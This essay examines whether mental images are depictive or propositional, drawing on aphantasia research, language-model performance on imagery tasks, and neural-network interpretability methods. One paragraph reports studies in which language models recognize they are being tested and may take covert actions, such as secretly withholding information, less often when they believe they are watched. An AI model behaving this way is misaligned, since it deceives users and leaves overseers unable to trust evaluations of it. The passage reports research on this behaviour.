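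Kosslyn could reply that people scan by sliding the image past the center, as his program does, rather than by moving a spotlight across the cortex. But then the scanning speed depends on how far the process shifts the image at each step. The layout of the cortex, like the array in his program, allows scanning time to increase linearly with distance but doesn't explain why it does.

The physical position of the cells may not even matter. If the cells of V1 were moved to random places while keeping every connection between them, with longer fibers where necessary, each cell would affect the same cells as before, apart from small delays. The person would presumably see and imagine much as before, but picturing a triangle would no longer produce a triangular pattern on the cortex. The rest of the brain depends on which cells are connected, so the explanation again relies on functional space,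 which critics such as Sterelny said explained too little.

The brain evidence is still useful because real neurons have fixed connections, many of them to near neighbors, whereas a programmer can let a process jump between any two cells of an array. If activity in an imagined scene had to spread through those local connections, people would take longer to move between places that were farther apart, and no theorist could adjust the reason to fit the data. Such a constraint would be the kind of fact about functional architecture that Pylyshyn asked for.

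The claim that the layout affects how people do imagery tasks is therefore the weakest of the four. There is good evidence that early visual cortex contains information about images, at least when they are detailed, and fairly good evidence that this information follows the retinotopic map. The evidence that people use this information is mixed. The patient's smaller images and the effects of magnetic pulses suggest that they do, but evidence from many patients with cortical blindness suggests that they don't. Removing or disrupting V1 also takes away both the information and its layout, so even a perfect experiment of that kind couldn't show whether people had relied on the layout or only on the information.

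A better test would disturb only part of the map. Suppose someone scans an imagined scene from left to right while a magnetic pulse disrupts the cells for a point halfway across, where the scene contains nothing relevant to the task. If the scan has to pass through that point on the map, a pulse that arrives just as the scan gets there should delay the answer, and an earlier or later pulse should have less effect. If people are using a list of positions that happens to be stored in V1, there is no obvious reason for the timing to matter.

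## People who report no mental images

Some people say they can't see anything in their mind's eye. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named this aphantasia. Some people have had it all their lives, and others develop it after a stroke, a head injury or an emotional disorder. People with aphantasia matter to the format dispute because they can do many of the tasks psychologists designed to study images. Either those tasks don't require an image, or these people have images they don't experience.

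### Questionnaires, rivalry and pupils

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. It asks people to form images and rate each of 16 items from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing), so totals run from 16 to 80. A total of 16 means no imagery, but many researchers classify anyone who scores 32 or less as having aphantasia.

Estimates of how common aphantasia is depend heavily on the cutoff. Jin, Hsu and Li (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, cite two studies that found a total absence of imagery in 0.7% and 0.8% of people, and one that found aphantasia in 3.9% with a looser cutoff. In another study, 8.9% of adults said they had aphantasia, but only 1.5% also had low scores on the questionnaire.

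Because the questionnaire relies on introspection, two people with similar experiences could answer it differently. Other measures don't rely on ratings. Imagining a pattern normally makes people more likely to see it in binocular rivalry, but Jin and colleagues report that this effect is minimal in people with aphantasia. Their pupils also respond to real light but not to imagined light. People with aphantasia therefore probably differ from everyone else in more than how they describe their experiences. But reports can still mislead. In one study, most participants with aphantasia reported poor auditory imagery, yet they did about as well as other people on an auditory imagery task.

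### Equal accuracy, different methods

In *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (2025), Liu, Zhan and colleagues tested ten people who scored 16 on the questionnaire and ten with ordinary or vivid imagery. Participants heard two names, such as "beaver" and "fox", and tried to picture each animal. They then heard a word such as "long" and chose the animal it described better. Other questions were about the colors of fruit and vegetables, the shapes of faces and written words, and whether cities lie to the left or right of Paris.

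The people with aphantasia rated their images at 1.1 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.5 for the others. They were about as accurate as the others but 0.21 seconds slower. They were also 0.43 seconds slower when they could see the pictures, so the delay wasn't specific to imagining. Eight of the ten said they tended to divide a picture into parts and label them, then recall the list of labels when asked to visualize it. They found complex or unfamiliar pictures hard to remember.

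An earlier study by Liu and Bartolomeo used similar tasks with 117 people. According to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, the people with aphantasia were again as accurate as the other participants but slower on everything except the spatial questions.

Visual working memory, which holds visual information for a few seconds, shows a similar pattern. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (Weber, Christophel and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 people with weak imagery to 20 with strong imagery. Participants saw two striped patterns, then a number indicating which one to remember. After ten seconds, they turned a new pattern to the angle they remembered. The groups did not differ significantly in precision, but the statistical evidence that they were equal was weak. Only five people in the weak group scored below 32, so the comparison is better evidence about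 weak imagery than about absent imagery.

Jin and colleagues also found no deficit in simple working memory tasks, but they found several studies in which people with aphantasia did worse when they had to remember small differences. In a study where participants drew scenes from memory, those with aphantasia remembered fewer objects, used fewer colors and relied more on words. Yet two studies of memory for locations found no deficit.

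A patient, MX, suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his performance on a mental rotation task with that of ten men and women of similar age and occupation. Their response times rose with the angle between two objects, as usual. MX was just as accurate, but his times rose only up to 40 degrees and then stayed essentially flat until 160. He said he was visually comparing the angles between the objects, which took him longer overall.

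MX's response times showed a difference in method that couldn't be seen in his accuracy. They didn't show the format of the representation he used. His method also may not be typical, since at least one other person who reports no images does take longer at larger angles.

### What visual cortex contains

Weber and colleagues also scanned their participants during the ten-second delay and used activity in early visual cortex to predict the angle each person was remembering. The predictions were about as good for weak imagers as for strong ones, and better than chance even for the five people who scored below 32. People whose remembered angles were easier to predict also remembered them more precisely (a correlation of 0.73).

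This is good evidence that early visual cortex can contain useful visual information without a vivid image. But the participants had to remember an angle rather than imagine a pattern, and they could have remembered it by keeping their attention on the place where a stripe had pointed. Weber and colleagues do not settle which format the information was in.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, asked people to imagine things. They scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 others, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia*. They could identify what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine from activity in V1, but the activity was unusual in two ways:

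- A program trained on patterns from seeing could not identify the imagined content, as Meng, Chang and colleagues, in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia*, an earlier version of the paper, report.
- The information was on the same side of the brain as the imagined pattern's place in the visual field. In seeing, each half of V1 represents the opposite side.

Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, says in UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that people with aphantasia seem to have "images of a sort" that are too weak or distorted to become conscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) reply in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that activity without a perception-like pattern shouldn't count as unconscious imagery. Their objection seems right about depiction. The main reason to think V1 activity is depictive is that V1 is laid out as a map used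 for seeing, and most of that support is lost when the pattern is on the wrong side of the map.

Other results don't fit together easily:

- Horikawa (2025), in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, trained programs on brain activity from viewing pictures. The programs then identified the kinds of objects people imagined, almost as well in people with aphantasia as in others. Here the code was shared with seeing, but it may have come from visual areas beyond V1.
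- Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, decoded the angles of imagined stripes from early visual cortex in three people with aphantasia and one other person. The cue was a double-headed arrow that indicated the angle, so part of the signal could have come from seeing the arrow.
- Liu and colleagues found no evidence of imagined content in V1 in either group, although they used an unusually powerful scanner. In a higher area, the left fusiform gyrus, both groups had information about the kind of thing they were imagining. The patterns for imagining and seeing were less alike in people with aphantasia.

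Wu and Yu (2026), in *A cortical hierarchical mechanism for subjective visual experience during working memory*, offer a possible explanation. They found that people with aphantasia had normal memory performance but weaker feedback from the parietal lobe to early visual cortex. A parietal area on the same side as the imagined location held what they describe as compensatory, non-visual representations. If this is right, people with and without aphantasia gave equally good answers using partly different representations.

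### Visual and verbal similarity

Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*. They used CLIP, a neural network trained to match images with captions. One part of CLIP processes images and the other processes text, and two things can be more similar in one part than in the other. For example, a crab and a sailboat are more similar in the image part. The researchers tested which part's similarities better matched the patterns in people's brains.

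In the scanner, 39 people with and without imagery saw two pictures, imagined one of them after both had disappeared, and judged whether a test picture was exactly the same. The groups were about equally fast and accurate. Both groups' brain activity matched the text part of CLIP. In the main analysis, only the activity of people with imagery matched the image part, and the groups differed clearly in an area toward the side of the left visual cortex while they were looking at the pictures. During the imagining phase, people with more vivid imagery showed a closer match to the image part, but the two groups didn't differ reliably.

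The experiment suggests that people with aphantasia and other people differ in how much visual content they represent. It does not show that the first group uses descriptions and the second uses pictures, because similarity depends on content as well as format. Judgments based on propositions about the outlines of objects could also place a crab near a sailboat, while judgments based on propositions about what the objects are for would place them far apart.

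### Three explanations of equal performance

One explanation is that people with aphantasia use descriptions, either in words or in more abstract propositions. This fits what Liu's participants said about labels, and explains why they had trouble with unfamiliar pictures. A rough label would be enough even for remembering an angle, such as "one o'clock" for the direction of a stripe. The hours on a clock are 30 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest hour causes an average error of 7.5 degrees. Judging from their precision, Weber's participants were off by about 10 degrees on average.

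The philosopher Bence Nanay suggests that at least some people with aphantasia have unconscious mental imagery. The Brains Blog's *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia* concludes that nobody yet knows whether this is true. The hypothesis offers a simple explanation of equal accuracy, because these people would be using the same images as everyone else. It is harder to reconcile with the binocular rivalry results, since an unconscious image of vertical stripes should presumably still make people more likely to see vertical stripes. A defender could say that the image is too weak to have this effect, but would then have to explain how it supports such accurate answers.

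In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips argues that people with aphantasia lack only visual-object imagery, which represents how things look, and that neither their reports nor the objective measures show a loss of spatial imagery. Intact spatial imagery would explain why they remember locations well and weren't slower on Liu and Bartolomeo's spatial questions. They would still need some other kind of memory to know which of two fruits is darker. However, Jin and colleagues cite studies in which people with aphantasia did worse than others on both object and spatial imagery. Spatial imagery could also use either an array or a list of coordinates, as could the representations of the blind students who rotated letters by touch.

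Equal accuracy can't decide between these explanations, but experiments that disrupt one kind of processing at a time might:

| What people use | What should disrupt it most | Activity in V1 while imagining |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Repeating irrelevant syllables | No pattern like seeing |
| Unconscious depictive images | Irrelevant light or pictures | A pattern like seeing, in the matching place |
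| Spatial imagery alone | Following a moving sound | Perhaps locations, but not color |

Weber and colleagues cite an experiment in which irrelevant visual input disrupted working memory in strong imagers but not in weak ones. This counts against the idea that weak imagers used the same images without noticing them. But memory stored as abstract propositions, unlike memory stored as words, might be unaffected by every disruption in the table.

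Shapes that are hard to describe would provide a further test. Tian's participants with aphantasia did as well as the others with meaningless shapes, which seems to count against the idea that they relied on labels. However, there were only six shapes, and people saw them repeatedly, so they had time to invent descriptions. An experimenter could use a new shape on every trial and make the wrong answers differ from it only slightly. If people with aphantasia still did as well as others, it would be much less plausible that they were labeling parts.

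### Different people, different formats

The results from aphantasia weaken any argument that a task requires depictive images because most people report images while doing it. But they don't show that everyone uses descriptions. The differences in rivalry and pupil responses suggest that reports of imagery reflect real differences between people. People with imagery may use it for tasks that others do in another way.

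The format could also vary within one person. Someone might remember a familiar animal as a list of parts, a route as a set of locations, and a striped pattern as activity in visual cortex. So mental imagery may have no single format, even if each of these representations has a definite one.

People's reports don't reliably show which format they are using. Weber's weak imagers had as much visual information in early visual cortex as the strong imagers, and a vivid image could still depend on a description. Most of the classic experiments averaged over small groups without measuring how each person did the task. If 4% of people have aphantasia, there was about a one-in-three chance that the 11 students who scanned Kosslyn's island included anyone with it. Researchers could repeat the scanning and rotation experiments with much larger groups, measure each person's imagery with binocular rivalry,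 and test whether the slopes of their response times differ with imagery strength.

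## Language models tested on imagery tasks

People with aphantasia often do imagery tasks as accurately as everyone else, but they might have images they don't experience. Some researchers have therefore turned to large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. If a system that works with words can do a task that supposedly requires a mental picture, perhaps the task doesn't require one.

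### Sixty objects described in words

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested language models on the kind of task in which people mentally turn a D on its side, hang a J from it and recognize an umbrella. They reworded 12 items from Finke's group and wrote 48 new ones, because the models might have read about the originals during training. In one new item, you imagine two lowercase o's pressed together, with a third o centered on top and a lowercase v underneath. The result could be balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream.

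One hundred American adults did 15 items each. They heard recorded instructions so that letters on a screen wouldn't influence what they imagined, and the researchers asked them not to draw. The models got the instructions as text.

Because an item can have several reasonable answers, 376 other people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high ratings to answers that only repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a b joined to a d. The researchers therefore rated every answer too and averaged the two ratings, so half of each score is the researchers' own judgment. They rated each distinct answer once, whether it came from a person or a model, which limited their ability to favor the models. But they knew what each figure was meant to be, which would help a model that found the intended answer more often than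 people did.

| Who or what answered | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025), high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025), high reasoning | 3.21 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |

*Scores from the September 2025 paper and its later revision, with each model's release date. The o3 scores are conversions from percentages in the September version.*

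A useless answer scores 1, so the human average is slightly less than halfway between the worst and best possible scores. People gave some version of "I don't know" in 54 of 1,500 answers, and the models never did. This explains little of the difference, since adding two points to each of those 54 answers would raise the human average by only about 0.07.

The evidence that o3 beat people is weaker than it first looked. The September version's significance test appears to have treated every point as a separate observation, so 180 answers counted as 900. In the revision, the result for o3 (*p* = .0067) does not meet the stricter threshold of .0028 that the researchers used for multiple comparisons. Several other models from 2025 did clearly worse than people, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both averaged about 2.1.

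Human participants who reported more vivid imagery did no better on the task (the correlation was −0.17, which was not statistically significant). One participant had the lowest possible score on the vividness questionnaire and the fifth-highest score on the task. One person is weak evidence, but the lack of a positive correlation across participants suggests that vivid images aren't what makes someone good at the task.

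### The argument for propositions

McCarty and Morales consider three formats the models might be using. The first is a picture-like image, which they think unlikely because the models have no known visual module and weren't generating images unless asked to. The second is a set of propositions, which the models would work through step by step. The third is a spatial representation that records where the parts are but not how they look. Earlier research found that models trained only on text can acquire spatial concepts.

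The researchers favor propositions, or at least a format that isn't pictorial. Two results seem to support this view. First, the models did better when they reasoned for longer in text before answering. GPT-5's average score fell from 3.35 at the highest reasoning setting to about 2.97 at medium, 2.53 at low and 2.04 at minimal. Second, o3's score fell from 3.21 to 2.77 when the researchers told it to generate an image at each step and use it.

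If the models have no pictorial imagery, the results refute Finke's 1990 claim that such tasks are "virtually impossible" without it. They would not show that people do the tasks without pictorial imagery, since people and models could use different methods.

### Text at both ends

However, a system's text input and output don't show what format it uses in between. A simple program could read the umbrella instructions, draw a D in a grid of cells, turn it, add the J, compare the result with stored shapes and print the word "umbrella". Its input and output would be text, but it would find the answer by inspecting an array.

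A model without a visual module could still have such an array. Kosslyn's array only has to be spatial in how processes use it, and training might produce one inside a network without an engineer having designed it. Even if pictures were ruled out, the format might not be propositional. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and it isn't obvious that these have truth values or rules of formation, as Anderson's definition requires. Anderson's argument about mimicry also applies here, because the models' answers could come from more than one format.

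The benefit of longer reasoning also has several possible explanations:

- The model may use the text to state propositions about the figure and draw conclusions from them, as McCarty and Morales suggest.
- It may need more steps of computation, whatever format those steps use. Kosslyn's program would also do worse if someone stopped it before it had finished adding parts.
- It may use the extra time to think of several objects and choose the best match.
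- It may write out something like a picture. A model can arrange characters in rows and columns to form a crude drawing, and this would be text that works as an array.

Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by giving a model the finished figure as a list of lines and asking only for its name. If longer reasoning helped just as much, the benefit would probably come from finding the name rather than constructing the figure. They could also check the model's written reasoning for drawings or lists of coordinates, although the written steps might not determine the answer.

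The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the average score. In *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models*, presented at a conference in May 2026, McCarty and Morales reported that people and models made radically different mistakes on many items. For example, a balloon with a string and a bow can look like a stick person if the proportions are wrong. The models also agreed with each other more than people did. These differences are good evidence that people and models do the task differently. They could come from a different format, but also from different processes or different knowledge of how objects look.

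### When the problem is a picture

*Artificial Phantasia* described every shape to its models in words. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, do much worse when they have to get the shapes from a picture.

In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested models on a version of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which a player moves other vehicles aside so that a red one can leave a parking lot. At the hardest level, no model did better than chance in February 2026, while five doctoral students solved more than 60% of the puzzles. But Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people when the researchers described the puzzles in text, using a list of each vehicle's coordinates, size and direction that a person would find extremely tedious to work with.

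The models may be misjudging where the vehicles are, which would make them fail whatever format they used afterwards. Their failures may therefore be weaker evidence that they think in propositions than they appear. In Anderson's terms, the fault could lie in the encoding rather than in the representation or the operations on it. At its high setting, GPT-5.1 wrote on average 13 times as much reasoning about the pictured puzzles but barely improved. This fits an encoding problem, because more reasoning can't recover a position that the model never extracted from the picture.

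Zeller and colleagues also help explain why generated images didn't improve o3's performance. Models that drew pictures as they reasoned generally did no better than models that used only text, partly because their drawings contained errors that accumulated from step to step. Giving the models correct pictures of every step helped a lot on a task about fitting shapes into an outline, but much less on the others. So o3's pictures may have been poor, or o3 may have been unable to use good ones. Either way, the result doesn't show what format o3 uses when it has no pictures.

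Success at mental rotation wouldn't show that a model had used a picture, because a program can rotate a description too. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) nevertheless calls the task particularly stringent, because continuous turning is hard to put into words. At present the models mostly fail it.

Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, showed GPT-5.2 a stack of cubes and three others, and asked which of the three could not be a rotation of the first. The model, a December 2025 version, was right 50% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people scored about 79% in an earlier study. The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 a tool that turned the objects on command and returned pictures of them. With the tool, it scored between 50% and 62.5% across ten runs.

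When the researchers added a command that put every object into a standard position, the score rose as high as 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could therefore recognize matching objects once they were lined up, but it rarely managed to line them up itself. It had a picture it could rotate but lacked the processes to use it well. The researchers call this deficit functional "aphantasia" as a metaphor, but the term is rather misleading because people with aphantasia usually succeed at such tasks.

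In *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026), Wang, Cai and colleagues found a more specific weakness in judging how far an object has turned. They showed models two views of an object, such as a piece of furniture. GPT-5.4 was right 97.9% of the time about whether the object had turned, but only 53.1% of the time about whether the turn was small, medium or large. People were right 88.9% of the time on the second question.

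People also found exact angles hard, but their mistakes were usually close, such as 45 degrees for 30. Three models that the researchers examined closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees on more than 90% of trials and did so even without the pictures, so these were evidently mostly default responses. Still, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the researchers could recover more about the angle from the models' internal activity than from their answers.

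The gap between people and models depends on the task. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) asked how many blocks in a stack would disappear from view after a 90-degree turn. In July 2026, people scored 46.4% and the best model, a version of Claude, scored 40.1%. On another task, the best models often gave the right total for the blocks in a stack but got simpler questions wrong, such as those about its columns or layers. People's answers were much more consistent with one another. A model can therefore give the right total without counting as people do.

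Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, found that rotation tasks became harder for vision networks as the rotations became more complex, much as people take longer to respond. But these networks put every image through the same number of layers, so an increase in their errors is not equivalent to the increase in response time that Shepard and Metzler measured in people.

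### Models that recognize a test

Language models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is loosely analogous to human participants picking up on demand characteristics. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took such actions. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that training reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing tests. In contrast, a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language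 Models* (2026), found that models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were in a test. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model may recognize a test without writing so. The analogy to demand characteristics is limited because Orne thought participants wanted to please the experimenter, whereas a model may just respond to features that tests had in its training. Recognizing a test is also a less serious problem for imagery tasks than for tests of honesty, because a model can't work out that a D and a J make an umbrella just from knowing that it is being tested.

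## Inferring format from the inside of a neural network

Language models' answers to imagery tasks don't show what format the models use, but researchers can also look inside the models, far more closely than they can look inside a brain. A neural network processes an input in stages called layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of these numbers, change any of them, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged, which brain researchers can't do.

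Researchers can also compare a network with an earlier version of itself, which in humans would mean testing the same adult with and without a lifetime of sight. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares language models before and after they were trained to handle images, and reports that the resulting vision-language models fail to use visual representations when a task is given as text.

### Probes and interventions

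A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Suppose a layer has three activations, *a*, *b* and *c*, and the probe estimates the length of a line of text as 10*a* + 5*b* − 2*c*. If the activations are 4, 1 and 2, the estimate is 41 characters. Researchers find the best weights on one set of inputs and test them on another. As with brain scans, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

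To find out whether a network uses the information encoded in its activations, researchers can remove some of them, for instance by setting them to zero (ablation), or replace them with activations from a different input (patching). Suppose a network is given a plot with a dot at (6, 1), and researchers patch in some activations from a plot with a dot at (2, 3). If the network now outputs "(2, 3)", those activations carry the position the network uses.

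An early and influential case involved Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by flipping them to their own color. Othello-GPT was a small language model trained on lists of moves, such as "A4", to predict legal next moves. Its training data included neither the rules nor images of the board. But whether a move is legal depends on the colors of the discs on the board, which change during play. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that the network represented the state of the board, and that altering this representation changed its predictions. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), argued that the representation was linear. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

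These results are good evidence that the networks represent the board, but not that they represent it as a picture. A probe gives the state of each square, and the researchers arrange the 64 outputs in a grid. The same outputs could also be expressed as 64 propositions, such as BLACK(D3). To show that the representation is depictive in Kosslyn's sense, researchers would have to find that the distances between squares affect how the network stores or processes them.

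### Knowing when a line is full

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a spatial task in much more detail. They wanted to know how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. A person can see the margin coming. The model gets only a sequence of numbers that stand for pieces of text, so it has to work out how full the line is:

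1. It adds up the lengths of the pieces since the last line break to get its current position.
2. It estimates the maximum width from earlier lines.
3. It compares the two to estimate how many characters are left.
4. It compares that with the length of the next word, and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

In one example, the limit was 50 characters and the line had 42. Adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

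A linear probe could read the current position almost perfectly, accounting for 98.5% of the variation. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each position from 1 to 150, they found that the averages lay along a twisting curve that needed about six dimensions to describe. The probe's success therefore didn't show that the model stores position as a single quantity that rises steadily. Similarly, measuring how high someone has climbed a spiral staircase tells you which step they are on, but not that the stairs turn.

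The model uses the curve's turns to estimate how many characters are left on the line. Some of its components rotate the curve for the current position so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width, at a fixed offset. The two match strongly only when the line is a certain number of characters from full. Several components with different offsets together give a precise estimate. The shape of the representation therefore affects the computation, which the evidence about V1 didn't establish for mental images.

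Interventions supported this account. Ablating the dimensions that contain the curve harmed the model's predictions much more when the correct continuation was a line break than when it was anything else. In the aluminum example, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the true position and added those for a different one. Doing this in only six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting.

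This representation doesn't fit either side of the imagery debate very well. At any moment the activations correspond to one point on the curve, and no part of them stands for a part of the line, so it isn't depictive by Kosslyn's definition. Like the proposition AT(DOT, 2), it holds a single magnitude, but it has no obvious predicate, and nearby positions have similar activations, which isn't true of numbers in a proposition. Gurnee and colleagues' own description is more useful than calling it depictive or propositional.

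Even so, they give four descriptions of it: the curve, the space that contains it, ten overlapping detectors (one active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from 45 to 65), and 150 separate probes, one for each position. They regard these as views of the same thing, which seems reasonable here because all four assign the same position to the activations. A probe can detect only a quantity that someone has thought to look for, and they say their first attempts with probes and patching made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly.

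### Dots that a model sees but can't report

Vision-language models usually have a vision encoder that processes the image and a language model that produces the answer. McCarty and Morales cite evidence that pictorial information disappears very early in the language model and turns into a linguistic representation. If so, this would help explain how a model could solve imagery tasks without pictures.

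*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on scatter plots with up to 16 dots, using questions such as where a particular dot was. Linear probes recovered the dots' positions from the vision encoders with 100% accuracy, even though the models often gave the wrong positions in their answers. In LLaVA-OneVision's language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. In LLaMA-3.2's, it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level, and in InternVL3's it stayed fairly high.

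So the loss varied between models, and it was a loss only in what a linear probe could read. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that in some models, information about objects and their usual colors was hard for a linear probe to read at one stage and became easy to read again later, so it must have been there all along in a form that the probe couldn't use. Tartaglini and colleagues also didn't test whether the positions had become linguistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists as an open question whether and how models build propositions out of simpler representations.

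One of their behavioral results bears more directly on format. Giving the models a correct list of coordinates helped two of them considerably with simple questions about a few dots. But the list made all the models worse at questions about the overall pattern of many dots, such as whether two variables were strongly correlated. The models may normally judge such patterns without anything like a list, or they may just be bad at handling long lists.

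### A map that can find anything

A probe maps a network's activations to a proposed representation, and it may succeed because the probe itself computes that representation. If a network stored a sentence in scrambled form and did nothing else with it, a powerful enough probe could unscramble the sentence, parse it and draw the scene it describes. The probe would output a picture even though the network never computed one.

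Interventions don't remove this problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a popular method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The test goes like this:

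1. A map, *φ*, converts the network's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variable.
2. The researchers replace those numbers with the ones from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver.
3. The inverse map, *φ*⁻¹, converts the list back into activations, and the network continues from there.
4. If the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would, it passes.

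The researchers adjust *φ* until the network passes as often as possible. When Sutter and colleagues allowed *φ* to be a complicated nonlinear function, language models passed 100% of the time even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task, so the apparent match must have come largely from *φ*. They also proved that if *φ* can be any invertible function, any algorithm that solves a task will fit any network that solves it. The proof has several conditions, including that no layer loses information about the input, but they argue that real networks roughly satisfy them.

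Sutter and colleagues don't cite Anderson, but their map *φ* works much like the function *f* in his proof that behavior cannot identify the format. Like Anderson's mimic, the intervention converts a representation, changes it and converts it back. In both cases, almost any theory fits because the conversion can be as complicated as necessary. Sutter and colleagues could see and change everything in the network, unlike psychologists who study only behavior, and still ran into the same problem. Access to the inside therefore isn't enough to identify the format without some limit on the map.

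### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried to count the explanations that fit one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

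The network was small enough for the researchers to search almost exhaustively. They found 85 different sub-networks that each performed the whole task perfectly on their own, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per sub-network. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervention. Both passed, and the researchers found 159 perfect ways to map them onto the network.

These totals exaggerate the uncertainty about format, because they count an algorithm found in two places as two explanations. But two different algorithms passed, which is more worrying. The median number of interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

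However, the number fell when one network had to learn several tasks, at least up to four. This fits Pylyshyn's idea that theories become easier to tell apart when they must explain many tasks with the same basic operations. Language models are much larger than these networks and are trained on far more tasks, and nobody knows which difference affects the number more.

### Two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a good reason to think that there is a fact about what goes on inside a network. The paper compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and returns its color, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to mutate. The researchers trained the other in the conventional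 way to copy the first one's output.

The pictures look identical, but the networks build them differently. In the Picbreeder network, a symmetrical pattern appears in the early layers, and later neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the layers contain an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture in meaningless ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a case in which two representations are equivalent to an observer but not to someone who intervenes.

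One objection is that the copy might be just as orderly if the researchers combined its neurons in the right way. Kumar and colleagues tried other combinations, and also changed many weights at once in random directions, but the copy still lacked the orderly variations of the original. This doesn't rule out a more complicated combination that would reveal the order, and a network that draws one skull is much simpler than a language model. But the experiment shows that someone who knows a network's entire output can still miss a large difference inside it.

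The same approach could distinguish the two models of the letter R that Anderson discussed. Changing one cell of the matrix adds or removes a dot, while changing one number in the description moves the end of a line. Anderson's mimicry covers normal operation, but *f* doesn't map these small changes onto each other. Researchers can also make the changes without first fitting a map, which avoids the problem that Sutter and colleagues found.

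### Limits on the map

The most common limit on the decoding function is that it must be simple. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a model of something only if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to that thing. They also recommend checking that the same kind of function can't recover the information directly from the input. For example, a linear function can roughly recover some geography from statistics about which words occur together, so recovering it from a network trained on those statistics wouldn't show that the network had inferred anything.

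Sutter and colleagues object that neural networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason in advance to expect them to encode all their information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they don't. Requiring linear maps builds an assumption about the format into the method for discovering it. The staircase is a milder example, since the linear probe succeeded but still gave the wrong idea of the shape.

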